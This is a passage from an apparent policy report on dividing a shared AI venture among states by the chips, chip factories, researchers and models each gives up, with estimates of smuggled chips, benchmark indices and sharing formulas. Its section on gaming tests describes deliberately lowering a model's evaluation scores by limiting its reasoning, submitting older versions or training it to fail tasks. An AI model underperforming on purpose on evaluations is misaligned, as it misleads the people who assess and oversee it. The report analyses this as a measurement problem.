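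It can even be unclear who the user is. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure also gives Chinese models a way to spread. When a Brazilian firm runs a Chinese model in an American company's data centre, a count by use could credit any of the three countries.

### One state's share under each count

Suppose the four states contain 10 million H100-equivalents. State A has 6.5 million on its territory, State B has 1 million and State C has 500,000, and in each case local companies own and use them all. The other 2 million are in State D, which has cheap electricity but no AI companies. B's companies own and use 500,000 of these. A's companies own the remaining 1.5 million. They rent 1 million to B's laboratories and use the rest themselves. If every state gives up everything that counts as its own, the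 pool divides as follows.

| Chips counted by | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 65% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Owner | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| User | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% |

With a renunciation pool of 40% of the venture, B ends up with 4%, 6% or 10% of the whole, depending on the row, even though the chips' locations and owners are the same in every row.

A can also easily manipulate the count by use. If A's government makes its companies cancel B's leases shortly before signing, B's share falls from 25% to 15% and A's rises from 70% to 80%. The American rule of November 2026 had other purposes, but a similar rule would have this effect under a key based on use.

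### Whose chips a state can give up

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the American government would mostly be surrendering company property. The companies do not own all of it outright, because outside investors own part of some data centres and others serve as security for loans. A lender might therefore have a claim on chips that a government had promised to destroy.

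In the example, D's government can cut the power to the data centres on its soil, and A's can order its companies to remove their chips. B's government can only tell its laboratories to stop renting. A's companies could then rent the same million H100-equivalents to someone else, and the world would have as much capability as before. B's laboratories would have made a sacrifice, but the other members would be no safer unless the chips also shut down.

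Counting chips by location fits what inspectors can see and credits the state that physically controls them. But it gives D a fifth of the pool for closing data centres that foreigners paid for. Counting by owner matches shares more closely to losses, although D could seize the chips and keep them running after A had collected its share. A workable compromise might be to credit each chip once, to the owner's state, and only after the host agrees to the closure. The host could receive a fixed fraction of the credit for agreeing.

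### Smuggled chips

All these counts are least reliable where someone has broken the law. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many smuggled chips had arrived by the end of 2025, working from both ends of the smuggling route.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips have left the legal supply chain by adding up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The total is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of it. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, reporters found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

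Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The scaling depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. For every 100,000 H100-equivalents that investigators find, the total would be a million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

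The other estimate starts from sales in China, where selling these chips is legal and traders advertise for customers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of traders by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 traders, with a single trader selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

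Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diverted shipments. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of that computing power.

The two estimates use different methods but are not fully independent, because several of the same traders appear in both and both rely on the work of a fairly small number of journalists. Averaging them produces a narrower range than either has alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published range.

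Other estimates agree reasonably well. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But he built on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and Epoch AI took its method of counting traders from the same source, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap does not prove smuggling, and it covers only one route. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, that sum would buy roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's median.

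A venture with only the US and China illustrates how the uncertainty affects a share. The five big American companies own about 15 million H100-equivalents. China acquired about 1.2 million legally, including chips it made itself.

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | China's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 million | 7.4% |
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 9.0% |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 11.0% |
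| 1.6 million | 2.80 million | 15.7% |

Across the 90% range, China's share varies by almost seven percentage points, or about $34 billion if the pool is worth $500 billion. The American share changes little in relative terms, falling from 91% to 84%, so China bears most of the risk of a wrong estimate.

The members can credit each state only for the chips it hands over, and should not divide the pool by an estimate like this. Crediting only those chips gives a state a reason to reveal what it has. In ordinary arms control, a state gets nothing for declaring a secret stockpile, but under the key, China's share would rise by 3.6 percentage points if it declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

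That reward might not be enough. If every other state had given up its chips, a hidden reserve would be worth far more than it is now, and China could keep more than a third of its computing power while appearing to surrender all of it. The United States would also have to accept that China was earning shares in the venture with chips it had obtained in breach of American law. The deal would probably have to include an amnesty and inspections to find any chips still undeclared.

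### Factories and the problem of time

Surrendering chips achieves little if states can buy new ones. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If every state had destroyed its chips then but the factories had kept running, new chips would have replaced the lost computing power within a year. The members therefore have good reason to reward states that give up the ability to make chips.

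Chips are a stock that the members can count on a single day, while a factory produces a flow of chips each year. To compare the two, the members must choose how many years of production to count. Suppose A gives up chips equivalent to 6 million H100s, B gives up 2.5 million, and C closes factories that make 5 million a year. C receives 37% of the pool if the members count one year of production and 64% if they count three.

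The time others would need to replace the factories is probably the most sensible choice, since the closure keeps chips off the market for that long. It is likely to be several years. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that chip production is already holding back data centre construction and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The members must also avoid crediting the same chips twice. C's factories would have sold most of their chips to companies in A and B, so if C earns a share for not making those chips, A and B should not earn one for not receiving them.

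Chipmakers print their processors on round slices of silicon called wafers. A factory's capacity can be measured by how many wafers it can process in a month, adjusted for the generation of its manufacturing process. TSMC's process for Nvidia's latest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million. A SMIC wafer should therefore count for about half as much as a TSMC wafer, and even less if more of its chips have defects. Huawei has shrunk the pieces of silicon in its processors from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because a flaw is less likely to ruin a small piece.

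The transistors are so small that only the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with light, can make them efficiently. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the Dutch company ASML makes almost all of these machines. SMIC can use older machines, but it then has to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from moving past a 5-nanometre process (roughly the generation TSMC used for Nvidia's H100) until at least the end of the decade.

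### Parts that are worth little apart

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging to connect that memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks wafers, memory and packaging separately each quarter, because a count of finished chips does not show which of the three is in short supply.

The scarcest part limits the output. Suppose there are enough wafers each year for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 8 million and enough memory for 6 million. The industry can make 6 million:

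chips per year = the smallest of (wafers, packaging, memory), each measured in chips

If the state that makes memory cuts production by enough for a million chips, a million fewer chips are made, but the same cut by the state that makes wafers has no effect on chip output because there are wafers to spare. Yet either state could stop all chip production by shutting down. The makers of wafers, packaging and memory can each truthfully claim that all 6 million chips depend on them, so their claims add up to 18 million.

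The formula is too strict because companies find substitutes. Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026, so it designed half of that year's AI chips to use a slower, more plentiful kind. Those chips are worse, but Huawei could still produce them. A state that gives up its memory production therefore removes less capability than the formula implies, and the difference grows as engineers adapt.

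Governments already face the problem of measuring how much of a shared factory's capacity one customer uses. A 2026 American rule requires exporters of certain Nvidia chips to China to certify that the exports will not use up manufacturing capacity needed for American customers. The think tank IFP notes that the rule provides no method for determining whether they will. A venture that rewarded Taiwan for its "AI capacity" would face the same problem, because TSMC's advanced production lines also make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

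### Huawei against Nvidia

China makes its own AI chips, so it has factories as well as chips to give up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap is much wider in H100-equivalents, with about 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that share to only 6%.

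Much of that output will be hard to repeat, because about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

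A key based on production would therefore treat China worse than one based on chips. It would also depend on the year, because China's weight relative to Nvidia's output could fall by about three-quarters between 2026 and 2028, even though Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. China would want to sign early, or to have members count each factory by what it could produce with unrestricted access to parts. The US would object that its own export controls are the reason China lacks that access, and that a state cannot give up chips it was never able to make.

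Estimates of China's current chip production also seem to differ. IFP estimates that the American rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia's H200, or about four times China's own production for the year. Since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, this implies that China makes roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. IFP may be leaving out chips made with foreign parts, and a treaty would have to specify whether those count.

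### How the chip-making states would fare

Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents do not clearly belong to any one state. American engineers design the chips, TSMC makes and packages them, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. If the members credit the designer, the US adds this production to its already dominant stock of chips, but if they credit the factory, most of it goes to Taiwan.

| State | What it supplies | Counting installed chips | Counting wafers, packaging and memory |
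|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced wafers and packaging | Small share | Very large share |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Small share | Large share |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Small share | Almost nothing |
| Japan | Materials and manufacturing equipment | Small share | Little |

All four do badly under a count of installed chips, because everyone outside the US and China together has only about 18% of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan gains most from a count of factory output. But it would be very reluctant to dismantle factories on which much of its economy depends, and a promise to stop making AI chips should earn less credit than dismantling the factories, because production could restart quickly. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, so the states would have to decide whether to count factories by location or by ownership too.

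While memory is the scarcest input to AI chips, South Korea can argue for a large share, because each unit that Samsung and SK Hynix stop making means fewer AI chips. If packaging became scarcer than memory, a measure based only on the next chip lost would give South Korea a much smaller share for the same factories.

A count of wafers, packaging or memory gives the Netherlands almost no credit, although the most advanced wafers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Japan has a similar problem, because its companies supply light-sensitive coatings, silicon and production equipment to chipmakers elsewhere. If Japan stopped supplying the coatings, factories would run short once they had used up their stocks. If ASML stopped making machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had, and would be held back only when those machines needed parts or when they wanted to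 expand. The Netherlands would therefore get very little credit for stopping if the count covered one year of lost production, and a great deal if it covered ten.

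## Measuring talent and model performance

A state that hands over its chips still has the researchers who used them and the models they built. The venture's members would need to measure both, but neither fits easily into a rule that divides ownership in proportion to the capability each state gives up.

### Counting researchers

Nobody keeps a register of frontier AI researchers, so analysts count the people they can identify from public sources. Some list the most-cited authors, while others count everyone with a paper at a large conference such as NeurIPS, which covers more people and includes younger researchers sooner. Analysts then assign each person to a country by current workplace or by origin, which can mean nationality, birthplace or the country of a first degree.

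In its case for a joint AI project by middle-sized powers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. It took the names on 25 October 2025 from Google Scholar's list of people tagged "machine learning".

The figure is so high largely because it counts anyone who either comes from or works in a country other than the US or China. A French researcher at a Californian company counts, and so does an American at a university in Toronto. Only 13 researchers are left out. In principle, all 87 who count could be working in the United States today. The figure is reasonable for the Initiative's purpose, which is to show how many leading researchers other countries might "call home", but it does not mean that those countries have 87% of the talent now.

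The list is also a rough guide. Researchers choose their own tags, and those in mainland China, where Google is blocked, have less reason to keep a profile. Citations take years to build up. The Initiative notes that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets and avoid revealing crucial technical information, so the list and conference counts may both miss some of the people who know most about building frontier models.

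Whether researchers are counted by workplace or by origin could easily decide which state gets the larger share. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 leading researchers, 600 work in State A, 300 in State B, 80 in State C and 20 in State D. Of those in A, 250 come from B and 150 from D, and everyone else works in their home state. A has 60% of the talent and B has 30% when researchers are counted by workplace, but A has 20%, B has 55% and D has 17% when they are counted by origin. Only the count by workplace comes close to what each state could give up, because B and D cannot order people in A to stop work.

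Using head counts also means assuming that each researcher adds the same amount. The Initiative suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If there is such a threshold, a state with half the necessary people has much less than half the capability, and a state just above the threshold could lose most of its capability by giving up a small team.

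### What surrendering talent could mean

Suppose B closes its frontier laboratories, which employ 300 leading researchers. Of these, 100 join the venture, 50 move to a country outside the treaty, and 150 take other jobs in B. B has lost all 300 from its frontier programme, but the 50 emigrants may now be building the same systems elsewhere. The 150 who stayed could return within weeks if the treaty collapsed, although their knowledge would go out of date after a few years away.

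If the members gave B full credit for all 300 researchers, half of that credit would reward a change of job title. They could credit only the 100 who joined the venture, but those people can resign, and B would have a reason to pressure its researchers into joining. Stopping researchers from leaving the country would raise a human rights problem. It seems better to give no share for head counts. The members could forbid frontier work outside the venture and pay for researchers' new careers from other funds.

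Head counts become an even weaker measure when AI does research. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that the American lead may be growing because US companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. If such tools triple each researcher's output, a head count would not show that 1,000 researchers with them produce as much as 3,000 without them.

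Strong AI systems may make each skilled person more important for now, since one researcher using them can do work that used to need a team. If the systems could do the research alone, though, output would depend mainly on how many copies a state could run. A state could then give up every researcher and keep its research capacity, as long as it kept its chips and its best model.

### From test scores to an index

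Model performance is easier to observe than talent, because outsiders can test any model they have access to. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as solving competition mathematics problems or fixing faults in real software, with a method for scoring the results. No single benchmark covers everything, so researchers combine many.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

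chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then scaled the scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

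The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar S-shaped curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the curve also has a separate slope for each benchmark, because scores rise more sharply on some tests than on others as models improve. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

Researchers convert an index into a lag in months by finding when the leading state first had a model as good as the trailing state's best. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

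### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most commonly quoted figure for the gap is seven months, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023. The gap varied between four and 14 months over that period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a lead of about seven months, based on Epoch AI's work, and adds that states' incentives on signing may be sensitive to the size of the gap. An average over several years may be a poor guide to the gap on the day they sign.

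More recent estimates are mostly lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a six-month lag. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives ECI scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. GPT-5.5, released in April, also scores about 158, based on the difference Epoch AI reports between it and GPT-5. Kimi K3 would then be about three months behind, or more if an earlier American model had already reached 158. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months.

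The gap also depends on the subject. Kimi K3 did much worse in cybersecurity than its overall score suggests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. By contrast, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity (about four months) than overall (six months).

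Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result for models whose weights anyone can download. It estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for leading open models through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). States that mainly fear cyberattacks and states that mainly want economic benefits would have reason to choose different tests, which would produce different shares.

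### The missing zero

A renunciation key depends on how many times as much one state gives up as another, not just on their ranking or the gap between them. Measuring that ratio requires a scale with a true zero, such as a count of chips, since a state can own none. Capability indices lack a true zero. They are like temperatures in Celsius, where the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is meaningful but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

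Suppose that A's best model scores 60 and B's scores 45. Dividing in proportion gives A 57% and B 43%. If the makers of the index had started the scale at what is now 30, the scores would be 30 and 15, and the shares would be 67% and 33%. The models, the tests and the 15-point gap are the same in both cases. With z as the level that counts as zero, A's share is:

share of A = (a − z) / (a + b − 2z)

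The test results don't determine z. Epoch AI states that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and that only comparisons between models are informative. Item response theory doesn't set a minimum capability either. Its formula gives even a very weak model some small chance of solving a task, so a model with no chance would need a capability of minus infinity.

The effect is large with real scores. If only the US and China took part and each gave up its best model, scored at 163 points for the US and 158 for China, the pool would divide as follows.

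| ECI level treated as zero | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 126 (about GPT-4, March 2023) | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| 157 | 85.7% | 14.3% |

Starting the capability scale at 150 instead of 0 would shift about $56 billion from China to the US if the pool were worth $500 billion. A higher starting point also magnifies errors in the scores. Epoch AI's range for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8 points. If the scale starts at 0, that uncertainty moves the American share by about one percentage point, but if it starts at 150, the share could range from 54% to 66%.

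Percentage gaps can have the same defect. China Daily reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from about 9% in May to about 3% in September 2026. On the ECI, the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is also about 3% of the American model's score, but 38% of that model's lead over GPT-5.

The percentage of tasks solved on a single benchmark does have a zero, since a model can solve none. But the ratio between two models' scores depends on how hard the tasks are, so the choice of test would largely determine the shares. On one set of mathematics problems that CAISI used, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, which would divide a pool almost equally. On CAISI's own software test, PortBench, they scored 78% and 41.7%, which would give the American side 65%.

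Members could instead divide shares in proportion to the odds of success, which also start at zero. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds on any given task. A key based on odds would give the two sides 93% and 7%, while their raw scores of 1,260 and 800 would give them 61% and 39%. The odds have a clear meaning, unlike the raw scores, but members would still need a reason to think that a state with 12.5 times the odds gives up 12.5 times as much. The method is also harder to apply to the ECI, because each benchmark has its own slope, so the ratio of the odds changes from test to test.

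### Months, task lengths and training compute

A lag of zero months means that a state is at the frontier, so lags can't be used directly as amounts of capability. To divide a pool, the members would have to convert them, for example by counting how many months of progress each state has made since some starting date. The shares would then depend on an arbitrary choice of date. If A is at the frontier in July 2026 and B is seven months behind, A has 40 months of progress since March 2023 and B has 33, so A gets 55%. Counting from January 2025 gives them 18 and 11 months, and A gets 62%.

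The members could instead estimate how far the world's best AI would fall back if each state stopped alone. The frontier would drop seven months, to B's level, if A stopped, and would not move if B stopped. This measure needs no starting date, but it gives A the whole pool and B no reason to join.

A month also does not represent a fixed amount of progress, mainly because the frontier has been advancing faster (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the frontier rose by about a quarter of an ECI point a month. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 1.25 points a month, so a seven-month lag represented about five times as much progress as in the earlier period.

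A rival can also lengthen the lag. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If the key depended on lag, the US could reduce China's share by tightening its export rules before signing. Even the week in which the lag is measured would matter, because the lag grows while the trailing state prepares a model and shrinks when it releases one.

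Task length is closer to a suitable measure for the key. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon is measured in hours and is zero for a model that can do nothing. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that the horizon for software tasks doubles about every four months. At that pace, a state three months behind has about 60% of the leader's time horizon, and one eight months behind has a quarter. B would receive 37% of a two-state pool in the first case and 20% in the second.

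The shares still vary a lot with the estimated lag, but they no longer depend on where the scale starts. Twice the task length may not mean twice the capability, however. A step from four hours to eight might matter little to an office but a great deal to a laboratory that wants AI to run whole experiments. The doubling time is for software engineering, where researchers have measured progress most thoroughly.

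Training compute, measured in FLOP, also has a true zero, but it is a poor guide to performance. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 90 times the 4 × 10²⁴ used by DeepSeek-R1. Their ECI scores were 138.7 and 139.3, respectively. A key based on training compute would give xAI's country 99% of the pool for a model that performed no better. It would also give a state a larger share for a wasteful training run than for an efficient one.

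Much of the data is also missing. Epoch AI lists the training compute of many leading American models as unknown and labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Developers can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes how Z.ai built that model from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and achieved much higher scores through further training alone. A measure that counted only the base model's training would rate both versions equally.

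A state also cannot give up operations it has already performed, only its capacity to perform more. If the members credit its chips, they have already counted that capacity.

### Gaming the tests

R is a state's baseline minus what it keeps, so a state gains by scoring as high as possible on the baseline test and as low as possible on the test of what it keeps.

Developers already have commercial reasons to aim for high scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it eight months behind. According to CFR, DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

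Small choices by the testers also affect scores. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics problems, scores were 5–10% lower. Secret tests are harder for developers to prepare for, but someone has to write them, and China would probably object to an American agency writing the tests that decide its share.

A state could get a low score even more easily, by limiting how long its model may reason, submitting an older version, or training the model to fail certain tasks. Safeguards can also lower the score, because a model gets no credit for a dangerous task it refuses. CAISI had some safeguards on the American models switched off before it measured their full capabilities. A state that wanted to look harmless after the surrender could leave all its model's safeguards on.

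Public tests also miss models that a developer keeps to itself or shares with only a few customers. CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for China's GLM-5.2. If the US and China divided shares in proportion to these scores, China would receive 34% if the US entered GPT-5.5, but 27% if it entered Mythos Preview.

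A government may not know what models its own companies have. American companies have agreed to share models with government testers, and *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI will provide versions with few or no guardrails. The members would need similar access to one another's unreleased models. Under the key, a stronger model earns a larger share, which gives a state some reason to grant that access, but declaring a model doesn't ensure that the state gives it up.

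### Capability learned from a rival

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a standard method, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of using false accounts to do it on a large scale. SCSP reports Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies were behind more than 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP also acknowledges that Chinese developers have made engineering advances of their own. Benchmark scores do not measure how much of a model's performance comes from those advances and how much comes from distillation.

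There is some reason to think distillation matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Such companies may stay close to the frontier on much smaller budgets partly through efficient engineering and partly by learning from American models.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down.

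The same distinction affects what China would give up. Suppose B is three months behind A while it can learn from A's models, but would fall to 12 months behind without them. If B stopped alone, it would give up a programme three months from the frontier. If A stopped too, B would have no new answers from A's models to learn from, so part of the capability it gave up would have disappeared anyway. A would argue for crediting only the part B developed itself. B could reply that its current model exists regardless of how it was trained, and that A's researchers also learn from published Chinese work. The members would have to negotiate this, because no benchmark can settle it.

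### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of releasing the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, as it prepared to publish GLM-5.3, acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model. A state cannot give up such a model, and every other state can keep a copy.

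This suggests a less arbitrary zero for the index. If everyone keeps the best published model, a state gives up only its capability above that level. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January 2026. The United States would then give up roughly four months of progress, and State D could start from the same downloaded model as everyone else if it had the chips to run it.

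China would do very badly under this rule because several of its leading developers publish their best models. If Kimi K3, at 158 points, were both the best published model and China's best model overall, China would score zero and the US, five points ahead, would take the whole pool. A state that expected such a rule would stop publishing weights well before it signed.

But China would also be giving up the ability to build Kimi K3's successors, which nobody can download. A model's score shows what a state's programme could do when it trained that model, but the members want the programme to stop producing better ones. Test results can help members check whether a programme's chips and people amount to frontier capability, but are a weak basis for dividing the pool.

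## Turning the measurements into shares

Unlike model scores, chips and chip production have a true zero, so the members can express the amount of either that each state gives up as a percentage of the total. They then need a formula to combine the percentages. In a new example, the four states have the following chips and factories.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (million H100-equivalents) | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
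| Share of all chips | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Share of advanced AI chip production | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0% |

If every state gives up everything it has, four plausible formulas divide the renunciation pool as follows.

| Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Chips and production weighted equally | 45% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| 80% chips, 20% production | 66% | 13.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
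| Geometric mean of the two | 51% | 16% | 33% | 0% |

C gives up the same things in every row, but its share varies from 4% to 44.5%. If the pool is worth $500 billion, the choice of formula is worth about $200 billion to C.

### Weighted averages

The second and third formulas are weighted averages. If w is the weight on chips, then:

share of a state = w × (its share of chips) + (1 − w) × (its share of production)

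This formula makes chips and factories substitutes at a fixed rate. With equal weights, one percentage point of the world's chips (250,000 H100-equivalents here) counts as much as one point of the world's production. With weights of 80 for chips and 20 for production, it counts as much as four points of production.

A weighted average also amounts to splitting the pool in two. With weights of 80 to 20, the members set aside $400 billion of a $500 billion pool for chips and $100 billion for factories. The weights are easier to judge as budgets, because the members can ask whether $100 billion is a reasonable price for closing all the world's advanced AI chip factories.

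The budgets need a safeguard, though. If C joined but kept its factories, A would collect two-thirds of the factory money for closing a tenth of the world's production, because it would split the money only with B. The members could instead pay each state according to its share of world production before the treaty. A would then receive $10 billion and B $5 billion, and the members would hold the other $85 billion until C closed its factories.

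The members could set the weights by deciding how many years of output to credit for a closed factory. Suppose the factories make 25 million H100-equivalents a year, as many as the four states already own. Epoch AI's figures imply that the real ratio is similar. If the credit covers T years of output, the weight on production is T / (1 + T). Equal weights then correspond to one year of output, and a weight of 80% on existing chips and 20% on production corresponds to three months.

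If other states would need three years to replace C's factories, production should get a weight of 75%. A would then receive 27.5%, B 7.75% and C 64.75%. A could fairly reply that a chip running today matters more than one C might make in three years, and that would justify lowering production's weight somewhat. But weights of 80 to 20 are hard to defend unless the factories are very easy to replace.

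Without an argument of this kind, choosing the weights is just a way of negotiating the shares. Each percentage point of weight moved from production to chips costs C about $4 billion and gives A $3.5 billion, with the rest going to B.

### The geometric mean

To use the geometric mean, the members multiply each state's two percentages, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, A scores √(80 × 10), or about 28.3, B scores 8.9, and C scores 18.4.

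This formula suits members who think that chips and factories are worth little without each other. A state with no chips or no factories scores zero, however much it has of the other. If B had no factories, its share would fall from 16% to zero, although it would still be giving up 4 million H100-equivalents. The formula also favours states with a balance of the two. B's 16% is slightly more than its share of the chips and three times its share of production, because A has few factories and C has few chips.

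A stricter version counts only the smaller of each state's two percentages. A then scores 10, B 5 and C 4, so C gets about 21% of the pool for closing 85% of the world's production.

Both versions are flawed because they assess each state separately, when what matters is which groups of states have everything required between them. Frontier AI needs both chips and factories, but they don't have to be in the same country. A presumably bought most of its 20 million H100-equivalents from C.

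### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group might divide what they achieve together, offers a formula that does look at groups. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Imagine the states joining the agreement one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Since the credit depends on who has already joined, repeat this for every possible order and take the average. With v(S) as the value that a group S can achieve on its own and n as the number of states, state i receives:

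φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

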